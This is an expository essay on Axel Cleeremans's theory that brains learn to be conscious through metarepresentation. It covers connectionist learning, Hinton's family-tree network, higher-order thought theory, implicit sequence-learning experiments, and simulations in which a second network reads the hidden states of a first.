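# Knowing that one knows: learned metarepresentation in connectionist models

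## What a network knows and what it knows about itself

Metarepresentation is the representation of a representation, such as a belief about one's own belief or the memory of having once known a phone number. Axel Cleeremans, a psychologist at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, and his colleagues have proposed that brains learn to represent their own states and that this learning makes them conscious. They built small artificial neural networks to show how such learning could work. Their proposal starts from the puzzle that a system can be right without being able to tell that it is.

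Blindsight is the best-known case. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some people blind in part of their visual field. They report seeing nothing there, but when asked to guess where a light flashed or which way a line tilted, some answer correctly far more often than chance would predict, while insisting that they are only guessing. Visual information must be influencing their answers without their being able to tell that they have it. Some researchers suspect instead that patients have faint visual experiences that they are slow to report. Experimenters have since asked one patient, GY, to bet on his guesses. Cleeremans (2014), in *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, takes blindsight as a sign that even a strong representation can stay out of awareness.

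Small neural networks are a convenient place to study this gap, because a modeller can read off every number inside them.

### How a network learns

A connectionist model, or artificial neural network, consists of simple units with connections between them. Each unit holds one number, its activity. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. Hinton (1992), in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, describes what a unit does in two stages. It multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of the connection and adds up the results, which gives its total input:

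xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢwᵢⱼ

Then it converts the total into an activity between 0 and 1, usually with this S-shaped function:

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

A total input of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, an input of 2 gives about 0.88, and an input of −2 gives about 0.12.

Units are usually arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data and the output layer holds the answer. Any layer in between is a hidden layer, where a network can form its own description of the data. As Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a network without hidden layers has no internal representation and must rely on the coding that the outside world provides. Hinton's example for a general audience is a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each of its 256 input units records whether there is ink in one small area. The network also has nine hidden units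 and ten output units, one for each digit.

The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training fixes this by reducing the error, which compares each output activity yⱼ with the desired activity dⱼ:

E = ½ Σⱼ (yⱼ − dⱼ)²

The training program uses backpropagation to calculate efficiently how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. For an output unit, it multiplies the difference between actual and desired activity, yⱼ − dⱼ, by yⱼ(1 − yⱼ), the slope of the S-shaped function. This product is the unit's error signal. Multiplying it by the activity of a sending unit gives the result for the weight between them. For example, if an output unit has activity 0.88 when it should have 0, and the hidden unit feeding it has activity 0.5, the result is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12 × 0.5, or about 0.046. The program then lowers that weight by a small fraction of this amount.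 Hidden units have no desired activity, so the program works backwards and replaces the difference with the sum of the error signals from the units each one feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. It repeats this process over many examples until the error is small.

The error drives all the learning in this procedure, but it is a quantity in the training program, not the activity of any unit. Once training stops, a digit recogniser that classifies a 7 as a 1 has no unit that registers the mistake. The outputs may show uncertainty, with two units at 0.5 where one should be near 1, but someone outside the network has to compare them.

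Backpropagation as described needs a teacher who supplies the right answer each time, and Hinton calls this the most serious objection to it as a model of how people learn. An autoassociator avoids the problem because it has to reproduce its own input on its output units, so the input is also the right answer. If the hidden layer is small, the network can succeed only by finding a compact code. Hinton's example is an image of a few ellipses on a grid of a million light and dark squares. Five numbers (one for orientation, two for position, and one each for length and width) specify each ellipse, so the image can be described much more compactly than by listing the dark squares. An autoassociator can take any pattern as its input, including the hidden activities of another network, a property the Brussels group later used.

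### Hinton's two families

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) is the clearest demonstration that hidden units can pick up something nobody labelled, and Cleeremans returns to it repeatedly. Hinton trained a network on facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each family has twelve members, and the two trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. A fact consists of a person, a relationship and a second person, as in "Maria is the wife of Roberto". With twelve relationship terms, there are 104 such facts. The network receives the first person and the relationship and has to produce the second person, or all of them where there are several (Colin has two aunts).

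The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relationships. Each group feeds its own set of six hidden units. Both sets feed a central layer of 12, which feeds another layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person. Hinton deliberately gave each person a single input unit so that nothing in the input would make Colin more similar to his sister Charlotte than to an Italian he has no connection with.

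He trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, 1,500 times through the set, until the correct output units always had activities above 0.8 and all others were below 0.2. Then he looked at the weights into the six hidden units for the first person. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another coded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. A third coded the branch of the family. Most units besides the first did not code nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had nearly the same code.

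This arrangement works because the answer always lies in the same family as the question and the two families are structured alike, so the network can store the relationships once and use a single unit to keep track of the family. None of the six person units coded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He reasoned that terms like "aunt" already settle the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person is redundant. One of the six relationship units did specialise in the sex of the second person. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) lists sex among the dimensions that the network captured, which is true of the answers but not of the people in the questions. This difference shows that hidden units track whatever helps with the task, regardless of how obvious it is to us.

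The network also generalised. Hinton trained it twice, from different random weights, and tested it each time on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right once and three the other time. Eight questions is a small test, but seven correct answers are hard to explain without the shared structure. The network had seen these people only with different answers in training, so association alone would have favoured the wrong answers.

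Cleeremans and colleagues grant that the network could be called aware of nationality in the limited sense that it responds differently to English and Italian people. But they deny that it knows anything about nationality, including that Colin is English, or that it has any knowledge of its own representations. The nationality unit's activity only influences the next layer. No output stands for "English", and the network can't sort the people by country or use the distinction in another task. Hinton could do both, but only because he had inspected the weights from outside.

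Adding an output unit trained to switch on for the Italians would let the network report nationality, which would make the information more useful. But the new output would be about Colin. It would not indicate that the network has a representation of Colin, or that this representation is reliable. Writers on the subject quite often confuse making content available with representing that one has it.

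### In the system, for the system

The philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith gave this limitation its standard description in their 1993 paper *The Cognizer's Innards*. They argued that what a network learns is knowledge in the system but not knowledge for the system. (The Brussels group writes "for"; Clark and Karmiloff-Smith wrote "to", as quoted in Dennett's *Learning and Labeling* (1993).) Dennett draws a comparison with the cuckoo chick, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest soon after hatching. There is an excellent evolutionary reason for this behaviour, but the chick doesn't know it.

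Networks appeal to Cleeremans partly because they make such cases easy to understand. In older symbolic models of the mind, knowledge consists of sentence-like items that have no effect until a central processor reads them. Cleeremans argues that these models leave no room for unconscious knowledge, because any knowledge that has an effect has been accessed, and awareness requires access. This follows only if access is also enough for awareness, but the premise he states is that awareness requires access. A defender of symbolic models can accept that premise and deny that access is enough. Cleeremans is still right that a network's weights affect behaviour directly, without anything having to read them first.

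McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, quotes Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's view that implicit knowledge is the endpoint of learning for a network but only the starting point for a human being. They called the next step in children's learning representational redescription. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) defines this as the process by which information in a cognitive system becomes progressively explicit knowledge to that system.

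Karmiloff-Smith's evidence came from tasks that children master and then begin to perform differently. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". A young child uses the phrase correctly. Somewhat later, the child may say "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", which is wrong but marks a distinction that the correct phrase hides. Later still, the child returns to the correct phrase, but now relies on a different representation, which may be open to conscious thought. Karmiloff-Smith stressed that success rather than failure drives this process. This is awkward for backpropagation, which changes the weights only in response to error and so stops learning when no error is left.

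In another example, a child of three or four can often draw a person, but only by following a fixed routine. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, describes an imaginary girl, Paloma, whom an experimenter asks to draw a man that does not exist. At first she can only run the routine. Later she can leave out a leg, and later still swap an arm and a leg. In Karmiloff-Smith's terms, her knowledge has moved from level I, where it is implicit in the procedure, to level E1, where its parts are separately available, and then to E+, where she can also become conscious of those parts and talk about them.

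Nobody has settled what happens inside Paloma. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested that a system might copy a trained network and prune the copy down to its essential units, keeping the original for everyday use. Abrahamsen thought this was the most promising idea in their paper, but she also offered a rival account that involves no new representations. On this account, Paloma already had the concepts of leg and arm, and she gains processes that apply them to her drawing routine. Carassa and Tirassa similarly objected that Karmiloff-Smith's model concerns how a system uses its knowledge, not how it represents it. Abrahamsen admitted a difficulty with her own account. General-purpose processes should help in every domain at once, but Karmiloff-Smith found that each domain develops on its own schedule. A drawing with a missing leg doesn't show which account is right, and neither does most of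 the behaviour that people cite as evidence of redescription.

Dennett suspects that redescription depends on language. A toddler mutters "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" before understanding the words, and such half-understood labels become objects that the child can store, compare and think about. A polar bear deals expertly with snow but, on this view, can't consider its concept of snow. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought instead that language is itself a product of the capacity to redescribe.

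The learner is supposed to do the redescription itself. McClelland describes work by Andrew Lampinen in which a pattern of activity specifies the weights of a second network. Further networks can then transform the knowledge in those weights, for instance turning a strategy for winning a game into one for losing it. This is quite close to treating knowledge as an object. But as McClelland says, Lampinen set up the redescription, and the network did not start it by itself.

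### Knowing that one knows

Redescription can improve Paloma's understanding of legs without giving her any thought about her own mind. For that she needs metarepresentation in the strict sense, which is a representation of another representation in the same system. Someone who walks into a shop and thinks "I've forgotten something on my list" has a metarepresentation, because the thought is about the person's memory and not about the groceries.

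According to the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, as Cleeremans summarizes it, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought, not reached by inference, of being in that state. Suppose a refrigerator has been humming for an hour. You have been hearing it in some sense, since you raised your voice a little, but on Rosenthal's view the hearing becomes conscious only when it occurs to you that you are hearing a hum. The condition about inference excludes cases like that of a blindsight patient who learns from the experimenter that his guesses were right and infers that he must be registering the light, but still doesn't consciously see it. The higher-order thought need not itself be conscious, so the theory avoids an endless series of thoughts about thoughts. Critics such as Ned Block find the approach deeply counterintuitive.

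Experimenters score two kinds of performance. Type 1 performance is how well someone judges the world, and type 2 performance is how well they judge their own answers. For example, two pupils who each get eight out of ten questions right on a test have the same type 1 performance. If one put a question mark beside exactly the two wrong answers, while the other felt equally sure of all ten, only the first showed much type 2 performance. On the standard description, a blindsight patient is like the second pupil, except that he feels equally unsure of every answer.

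In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge* (1999), Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner treat knowledge as an attitude towards a true proposition, any part of which can be explicit or implicit. Cleeremans illustrates their hierarchy with a flower. A person can explicitly represent only the property (yellow), or that the flower has it (the flower is yellow), or also that this is a fact, or finally their own attitude (I know that the flower is yellow). Each level requires the lower ones to be explicit too. Knowledge is content-explicit when a person represents what is known, and attitude-explicit when the person also represents knowing it, believing it or guessing it. A quiz contestant who says "Ottawa" and has no idea whether she remembered it or made it up has content-explicit knowledge of the capital of Canada. If she can add "I'm not guessing, I know this one", her knowledge is attitude-explicit.

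Good type 2 performance doesn't prove attitude-explicit knowledge. The contestant might hit the buzzer slightly harder when she is right, and an experimenter who measured the force could separate her right answers from her wrong ones very well. Some state in her tracks her accuracy, but that doesn't mean she represents herself as knowing anything.

### What "self-awareness" can mean

So claims that a network or a person is self-aware need some care, because the word covers several abilities that can exist apart.

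The most modest form is monitoring one's own accuracy. A weather forecaster does this well if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. Monitoring requires only a quantity that rises and falls with the chance of being right and some way for that quantity to affect what the system does, so a system can do it without a concept of belief.

Knowing one's attitudes requires more than a measure of confidence. Lying in bed, you wonder whether you remember locking the front door or only meant to lock it. The content is the same in both cases, a locked door, and you are trying to establish your relation to it. A single number for confidence can't distinguish the two, since you can be just as confident about an intention as about a memory.

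Having a concept of oneself is different again. A shopper might see on a security screen that somebody's bag is open, and then realise that the bag is hers. She had an accurate representation of herself from the start, but at first she lacked the thought "that's me", which connects the figure on the screen with the body she moves and the past she remembers. Having such a concept doesn't guarantee the more modest abilities either, since people with a rich idea of who they are can be poor judges of their own accuracy.

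Versions of higher-order thought theory differ in how much of a self they require. In Rosenthal's version, the thought is that *I* am seeing a letter J. Cleeremans also gives a weaker version, in which the brain that holds a representation of the letter J also represents that such a representation exists at that moment. This version doesn't include an "I", so a network could satisfy it far more easily.

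Cleeremans and colleagues (2007) propose that a network observing another's hidden units could monitor how well the other is doing by judging whether a pattern is familiar. They conclude that this mechanism offers the beginnings of an account of attitudes such as belief, hope and fear. They also imagine a camera that comes to prefer some colours to others and knows that it does, which they see as the beginning of a self. Their simulations bear directly on monitoring, but the claims about attitudes and selves need further argument, which they look for in a theory of how brains learn.

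## The theory that a brain learns to be conscious

Cleeremans calls his theory the radical plasticity thesis. Plasticity is a brain's capacity to change with experience. Nearly everyone accepts that it affects what experience is like. A wine expert, for example, gets more from a sip than a beginner does. Cleeremans makes the stronger claim that a brain that had learned nothing about its own states would have no experience at all.

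The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Neural activity is not conscious in itself.
2. Learning makes some of a brain's representations strong, stable and distinctive.
3. A representation of this kind becomes conscious only if the brain has also learned a metarepresentation of it.
4. Nothing has experiences unless it cares about the states it is in.
5. Therefore, a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations in a way that gives them value for it.

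The theory's wording has changed over the years. In 2007 Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali proposed that a second network could learn about the states of a first. Cleeremans (2008), in *Consciousness*, generalized this into the thesis that experience occurs if and only if a system has learned about its own representations of the world. He discussed caring in that chapter but left it out of the definition. Cleeremans (2011) added it, requiring that the representations have acquired value for the system. *Learning to be conscious* (Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, 2020) gives prediction and other people a much larger part.

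The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. The premises list things that experience requires, which supports the "only if", but Cleeremans also needs the claim that experience requires nothing else to support the "if". He seems less confident about the "if", since the 2011 and 2020 papers both discuss sufficient conditions under a heading that ends in a question mark.

### Thermostats and cameras

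The thermostat example comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks that experience may be one aspect of information, alongside its physical aspect. If he is right, even a device that only switches between two states might have a very simple experience. Cleeremans disagrees, arguing that a thermostat doesn't know that it is sensitive to temperature and doesn't care whether the room is hot or cold. He uses the first point to support the premise about metarepresentation and the second to support the premise about caring.

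Cleeremans then imagines a talking thermostat that constantly announces the temperature and its own decisions. Such reports are how we usually find out that a person is aware of something. He still thinks the thermostat is clearly not conscious, because someone has merely added a reporting process to a switch. In his view, it would come closer to being conscious if it cared about some temperatures more than others and had learned these preferences.

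It is less clear why the learning matters. If a factory built a thermostat with exactly the circuits that another had acquired by learning, the two would work the same way from then on, and the example gives no reason to call only one of them conscious. Cleeremans argues that cognitive systems need learning to get self-knowledge and preferences. That may well be true of brains, but the "only if" in his conclusion also rules out consciousness in a system that got them some other way, and he needs a further argument for that.

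The camera example mainly supports the premise about caring. A person sees a patch of red while a camera records it. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who devised the comparison, explains the difference by the amount of information and how it is combined. The person's state is one of billions, while a simple light detector has only two, and the person integrates many inputs, while the sensors on a camera chip don't interact. Cleeremans thinks this explanation omits the most important difference, which is that seeing red affects the person. It may remind them of the dress a prom date wore twenty years ago, or make them vaguely anxious. Colours have no such effect on the camera. He concludes that what it is like to see red consists entirely of the sight's emotional value and the person's learned associations with it. He adds that the camera has no brain with which to register its own states,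 so the example also gives some support to the premise about metarepresentation.

Cleeremans anticipates the objection that we can imagine an agent retrieving all the right memories, each with its emotional value, and still experiencing nothing. He replies that such a zombie would be a mere simulation, and that any real agent with motives it had developed itself would have experiences much like ours. This restates his position and probably won't persuade anyone who finds the zombie conceivable.

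Caring also needs a clearer definition. In 2008 Cleeremans described it as behaviour rooted in emotional motivation, such as the motivation to survive, to mate or to find food. In 2011 he also spoke of learned preferences, which are much easier to acquire, since any program that learns from rewards ends up favouring some states over others. In 2020 he and his colleagues denied that such preferences are enough. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo, which plays better than any human but, they say, has no reasons of its own for playing. They hold that experience has value in itself for the one who has it, and is more than a by-product of rewarded action. They don't give a test to distinguish an agent that cares from one that has merely learned to prefer. Without such a test, the caring premise excludes machines largely because most of us already doubt that they are conscious.

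### What practice does to a representation

The premise about learning relies on three properties that Cleeremans groups as quality of representation. Stability is how long a pattern of activity can last. Strength is how many units take part in it and how active they are. Distinctiveness is how little the pattern overlaps with the patterns for similar things. Someone who has just met a pair of twins represents them with heavily overlapping patterns, while the twins' mother does not.

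All three are matters of degree, and learning raises them over time. Cleeremans assumes that a brain can't process information without learning from it, whether its owner intends to learn or not. Part of this learning is Hebbian, which means that a connection grows stronger whenever the units at both ends are active together. In its simplest form, the change in a weight is

Δwᵢⱼ = η yᵢyⱼ

where yᵢ and yⱼ are the two activities and η is a small constant. There is no error in this formula, so a network that learns this way can keep changing after it has mastered a task, as Karmiloff-Smith's children do. Cleeremans's framework includes error-driven learning too, for mastering particular tasks.

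He divides learning a skill into three stages. A beginner's representations are weak and can influence behaviour only in combination with other information. With practice they become strong enough to determine a response on their own, and the person can control them. With much more practice they become automatic and so strong that they are hard to control again. For example, someone learning to drive has to think about every gear change, but after years of practice may drive home without remembering any of them.

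Cleeremans connects these stages to experience with a simple sum. For a representation of quality q,

availability to experience(q) = potency(q) + availability to control(q)

Potency, the power to influence behaviour, keeps rising with the quality of a representation, while availability to control rises and then falls. In an invented example, a weak representation has a potency of 0.1 and an availability of 0.1, which sum to 0.2. An intermediate one has 0.6 and 0.9, which sum to 1.5, and an automatic one has 1.0 and 0.2, which sum to 1.2. Experience therefore peaks at intermediate quality and dims as a skill becomes automatic, provided that availability falls faster than potency rises.

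Everyday cases fit this quite well. People rarely notice how they walk until they stumble. Skilled readers asked to count every letter F in a passage often miss the ones in "of", because they no longer attend to such short words. But Cleeremans drew the curves from intuition, without measuring any of the three quantities. The prediction that awareness should change direction as expertise grows, spelled out in 2020, is more testable. The 2020 paper also predicts that people's judgements of their own accuracy will lag behind their performance at first and run ahead of it later, as when someone is sure of knowing an answer before being able to give it.

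High quality is not enough for consciousness, according to Cleeremans, because people can miss things that they must be representing well. In inattentional blindness, for instance, someone who is concentrating on one thing fails to notice another in plain view. He therefore lists four ways in which knowledge can stay out of awareness:

- It exists only in the connection weights and not in any pattern of activity.
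- The pattern of activity is too weak, as with a word flashed too briefly to see.
- The pattern is strong enough, but no metarepresentation targets it.
- The pattern is so strong that it works automatically. Cleeremans hesitates to call this unconscious, since attention can bring it back.

Cleeremans says people are unaware of a word flashed too briefly because its representation is too weak: "You cannot know what is not (sufficiently) there." He attributes blindsight to a missing metarepresentation instead. Because the theory allows both explanations, it can account for almost any lack of awareness after the fact, unless experimenters measure the quality of the representation separately, for example from brain activity.

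### Learned metarepresentations and Rosenthal's thoughts

Cleeremans uses hallucination to show what a metarepresentation adds. When a network trained to recognise digits is shown a 9, a certain pattern appears over its hidden units and leads to the answer "9". If someone activates the same hidden pattern directly while the input is blank, the network gives the same answer, because nothing in it represents where the pattern came from. A separate network could learn which inputs normally accompany which hidden patterns, and then detect when a pattern occurs without its usual input. Cleeremans considers this kind of internal monitoring part of what conscious experience is.

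His theory belongs to the same family as Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory. Both men accept that higher-order states can be unconscious, but they disagree about what such a state has to be and where it comes from.

For Rosenthal, the higher-order state is a thought that a person has and that uses concepts such as seeing, whereas for Cleeremans it can be non-conceptual and subpersonal. For example, a group of neurons might track how reliable the signals from the eyes are without the person thinking anything about seeing. Cleeremans and colleagues add that such states can occur anywhere in the brain and are plastic in the same way as the representations they target. Metarepresentations can therefore be weak at first, improve with practice and eventually become automatic. Rosenthal's theory specifies which states are conscious, and Cleeremans also wants to explain how a brain comes to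 have the higher-order states that make them conscious.

This change has the advantage that babies and animals can see consciously without a concept of seeing. But a weaker requirement is also easier to meet by accident. Each layer of an ordinary network recodes the layer below it, and few people think this makes the network aware of anything. To exclude such cases, Cleeremans required in 2011 that the redescription take place outside the causal chain that produces the first response. Some of his group's simulations break this rule, because the second network takes input from the hidden units of the first. As of 2020, he and his colleagues had left open how much independence a metarepresentation needs.

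They offered a different criterion and illustrated it with three neurons. Neuron A regularly activates neuron B, so B's activity indicates A's. B therefore represents A, but for a metarepresentation they require a third neuron, C, that represents the relationship between A and B. In the brain, for example, activity in the supplementary motor area precedes activity in the primary motor cortex, which sends movement commands. The brain "knows" this only in the sense that the connection exists. If it learned an active representation of the link, Cleeremans suggests, the person would experience it as an intention to move.

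The drawing of the three neurons leaves open what C represents. A neuron that fires whenever A and B are active together might represent their relationship, or it might only detect two events at once, as a visual neuron might respond to a line that is both red and vertical. To represent the relationship, C would presumably have to play some further role, such as helping the brain notice when B fires without A. The hallucination example includes such a role, which is missing from the description of the three neurons.

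### Three loops

In 2020, Cleeremans and colleagues renamed the theory the self-organizing metarepresentational account. "Self-organizing" means that the learning happens largely without a teacher. The account still assumes that neural processing is unconscious in itself, that it is graded and takes time, and that the brain never stops learning. Cleeremans and colleagues now describe this learning as prediction and place it in three connected loops.

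In the inner loop, the brain learns to predict how activity in one of its regions will affect activity in others. In the perception-action loop, a person learns what their actions do to the world. For example, it is hard to tickle yourself because your brain predicts the touch and weakens the sensation. In the self-other loop, a person learns what their actions do to other people, which is harder because people's reactions depend on states that nobody else can see. A ball thrown at a wall always comes back, but a friend who is annoyed may walk off instead of returning it.

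The self-other loop is supposed to give a child a model of what an agent is, which it couldn't get by observing itself alone. The child has to build this model to predict other people, and it can then apply the model to itself. Cleeremans had already suggested in 2011 that parents speed this up by acting as external selves. When a father tells a screaming toddler that she is tired, he gives her a description of her state that she can't yet produce.

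According to the 2020 paper, the inner loop depends on the other two, so a brain that only monitored itself would not become conscious. The evidence for this is thin. The paper calls the evidence that a brain learns about itself scant, and its one example is a finding that the brain anticipates the metabolic needs of particular regions. To do this, the brain must predict what a region will need, but it doesn't have to represent what that region represents. The research on tickling is much stronger, but it concerns the perception-action loop. The claim that experience depends on the social loop rests on arguments from development and from theories of social cognition, and no experiment in the paper tests it directly.

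The account also draws on global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Higher-order theorists often treat this theory as a rival to their own. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that repeated redescription could produce the workspace, since redescribing knowledge makes it available to more systems.

Near the end they ask who is conscious and name three conditions: enough processing power to simulate aspects of oneself, systems that continually learn to predict, and a social environment rich enough to build a model of oneself from. They leave open which organisms qualify. Read strictly, these conditions would exclude a clever animal that lives alone, and perhaps a newborn baby for some time. Many people would take either result as a reason to doubt the theory. The list omits caring, although the same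 paper says that experiences occur only in beings that have learned to care more about some states than others. It is unclear whether they think the three conditions already guarantee caring.

A European Research Council grant for a project named RADICAL paid for much of this work. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's site for research results, describes the project's main goal as developing a theory that starts from the idea that the brain learns to be conscious. The project developed this idea, so completing the project doesn't count as independent support for it.

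Cleeremans returned to several of these questions in *Consciousness science* (2025), a review written with the neuroscientists Liad Mudrik and Anil Seth. They keep the distinction between sensitivity and awareness, now with a phone camera and a Venus flytrap as examples. They see no evidence of experience in AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and point out that it was the developers who celebrated with champagne. They describe higher-order theories more cautiously than the 2020 paper did, saying that these theories don't yet fully specify how one brain state "points" at another, or what determines which state it points at. The inner loop and neuron C have the same gap. They mention a project under way that compares the predictions of four higher-order theories. Such comparisons are rare. In an earlier survey they cite, only 7% of experiments set out to test more than one theory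 of consciousness, and only 15% ended up challenging a theory.

### Learning a sequence without noticing it

Psychologists can test one consequence of the theory without first agreeing on what experience is. If practice gradually strengthens representations, and the brain gradually learns about them, then people who learn a pattern without trying to should become aware of it gradually.

The standard experiment is the serial reaction time task. In a typical version, a mark repeatedly appears at one of several places on a screen, and the participant presses the matching key as quickly as possible. The experimenter doesn't mention that the places follow a fixed sequence. When a new sequence replaces it, responses slow down, which shows that the participant had learned the old one. Many participants still can't report the old sequence. They may predict the next place correctly but bet little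 on their prediction. Others can eventually recite the whole sequence, and the dispute is about how they gain that ability.

*What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* (Esser, Lustig and Haider, 2021) compares the radical plasticity thesis with the unexpected-event hypothesis, which Frensch and colleagues put forward in 2003. According to that hypothesis, implicit learning changes how people behave, and at some point they notice the change. A woman doing the task might notice that she pressed the key before the mark appeared, look for an explanation and perhaps discover the sequence. She would then have worked out new, conscious knowledge, separate from the implicit knowledge that caused the early key press. Cleeremans also thinks that conscious knowledge needs a new representation, so the two accounts differ mainly on whether conscious knowledge grows gradually with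 practice or begins with a surprise.

Haider, who co-wrote the review, also ran several of the experiments it relies on. In one of them, she and Frensch varied the pause between a response and the next mark, so that some participants had the chance to respond too early. Those participants developed more explicit knowledge. When Rünger and Frensch replaced the trained sequence with a new one partway through, participants gained more explicit knowledge than others who had the same amount of training on a single sequence. If awareness depended only on how much the sequence had been strengthened, the interruption should not have helped. Rünger and Frensch think that people noticed they had suddenly slowed down and concluded that something about the task had changed.

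Esser and Haider kept the amount of practice equal in a different way, by giving all participants the same number of regular and random trials. For some, the two kinds came in separate short blocks, and for others they were mixed together. The short blocks produced more explicit knowledge, which they attribute to people feeling the task become easier and harder by turns. A defender of Cleeremans could reasonably reply that equal numbers of trials don't guarantee representations of equal quality, because random trials scattered through a sequence break it up and could make its representation less stable and distinct.

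That reply doesn't account for another of Haider and Frensch's experiments, in which they offered participants a harmless explanation for their early responses, such as a lapse of attention. Early responses then no longer led to more explicit knowledge. The explanation shouldn't have weakened participants' representation of the sequence. More likely, they stopped looking for a cause because they thought they had one. Schwager and colleagues found similar evidence. After an unexpected event, people learned a new sequence just as well as the one they had practised. If the conscious search had drawn on their implicit knowledge, they should have learned the practised sequence better.

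Another finding seems to favour sudden insight but is harder to interpret. Some participants' reaction times drop abruptly during training, and most of these participants can describe the sequence afterwards. But Esser and colleagues rightly point out that a slow process can also have a sudden effect, as when a slowly filling bucket overflows. The drop in reaction times shows when people began to use their knowledge deliberately, but it doesn't identify the cause.

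The 2020 version of Cleeremans's theory can accommodate surprise better than the earlier versions because its learning works by prediction, and a failed prediction is a kind of surprise. But those predictions are unconscious, and the result of the experiment with the harmless explanation depended on what people consciously believed. His group's simulations don't cover this either, because their networks learn whether answers are correct, while the participants seem to have noticed speed and ease.

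A distinction by Scott and Dienes partly reconciles the two accounts. In a related task, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. They may gradually learn to trust their sense that a string looks right, which Scott and Dienes call judgement knowledge, without knowing any of the rules, which would be structural knowledge. Gradual learning about one's own states could plausibly produce this trust. Finding the rules seems to take deliberate hypothesis testing, and the experiments on unexpected events mostly concern that process. On this reading, the evidence counts against gradual strengthening as an explanation of how people discover a sequence, but it could still explain how they come to trust their answers.

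Neither result would settle whether brains learn to be conscious, since the participants see every mark consciously from the first trial, whether or not they find the sequence. The unexpected-event hypothesis can't replace Cleeremans's theory, because it starts with a person who is already aware of what her fingers are doing.

### Training with accuracy held equal

A closer test would measure whether training changes how clearly people see something, or how sure they are of it, apart from improving their performance. Cleeremans and colleagues cite work by Schwiedrzik and colleagues (2009) on metacontrast masking, in which a second shape appears around where the first one was and makes the first hard to see. With practice, both sensitivity and perceptual awareness increased. The theory predicts this, but we would also expect it if people simply report seeing more whenever they can discriminate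 more.

Experiments that keep accuracy constant avoid this problem. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite studies in which interfering with the prefrontal cortex changed subjective aspects of perception, such as confidence, without changing performance. Some of the researchers used magnetic stimulation, which involves no learning. Others used neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their own brain activity by receiving feedback on it. The neurofeedback result is closer to the evidence Cleeremans needs, because learning changed how people judged their perception without making it more accurate. But confidence is not the same as experience, and the researchers chose which brain activity to reward, whereas in the theory the brain is supposed to learn about itself without such help.

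A more natural version of the test would train one group on faint shapes, then make the shapes fainter until the group did no better than untrained people did with the original shapes. If the trained group reported seeing the shapes more clearly than the untrained group, practice would have changed something besides accuracy. The experimenters would still have to rule out that training had only made people more willing to say "I saw it".

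## A second network that reads the first

In 2007, Cleeremans and colleagues tried out their proposal in two small simulations. In both, a first-order network learned to recognise digits while a second-order network received the first one's hidden activities as input. In one, the second-order network had to reconstruct the whole state of the first-order network. In the other, it had to bet on whether the first-order network's answer was right.

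### Reconstructing a network from five numbers

The first-order network in the reconstruction task had 20 input units for the shape of a digit, five hidden units and ten output units, one for each digit. After each digit, the program copied the five hidden activities onto the five input units of the second-order network. That network had either ten or five hidden units and 35 output units, one for every unit in the first-order network.

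Suppose the first-order network receives a 7 as input and outputs "1". The second-order network receives only the first-order network's five hidden activities, and it should reproduce those activities, the shape of the 7, and the mistaken answer "1". Reproducing the mistake counts as a success because the second-order network's task is to describe the first-order network, not to name the digit.

An epoch was one pass through the ten digits. Cleeremans and colleagues trained five networks of each kind for 1,000 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was 0.1, and the momentum, which sets how much of the last change carries over into the next, was 0.9. They tracked progress on both tasks with the same measure:

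error proportion = error in this epoch / error before training

The error here is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared difference between actual and desired activities. The error proportion is 1 for a network that has made no progress and 0 for a perfect one.

The first-order network's error proportion fell faster at first, but after 50 to 100 epochs the second-order network's was lower. The gap then narrowed, and in the version with five second-order hidden units, the first-order network's error proportion was eventually lower again.

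Cleeremans and colleagues are most interested in the middle period. They think the first-order network's hidden patterns are by then stable enough for another network to use, although the first-order network can't yet get its error proportion below 0.40. They say the second-order network is extracting information about the first-order network's overall state that isn't available to the first-order network. For awareness, this would mean that some of what a system has learned could be metarepresented quite early, before the system has mastered its task.

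It is hard to get this from the curves, because an error proportion means different things on the two tasks. Suppose that every output unit starts with an activity near 0.5, so that the error before training is about 0.5 on any target that is either 0 or 1. In naming digits, each output unit should be on for one digit in ten. A network that ignored the digit completely and always gave every output unit an activity of 0.1 would have an average squared error of

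0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

The square root is 0.3, so its error proportion would be 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. If one of the shape units that the second-order network has to reconstruct is on for half of the digits, the network can't get its error on that unit below the starting value of 0.5 without telling the digits apart. Its error proportion there would stay at 1. A network could therefore reach 0.6 on the first task without telling the digits apart at all, but would have to tell them apart to some extent to reach 0.6 on the second.

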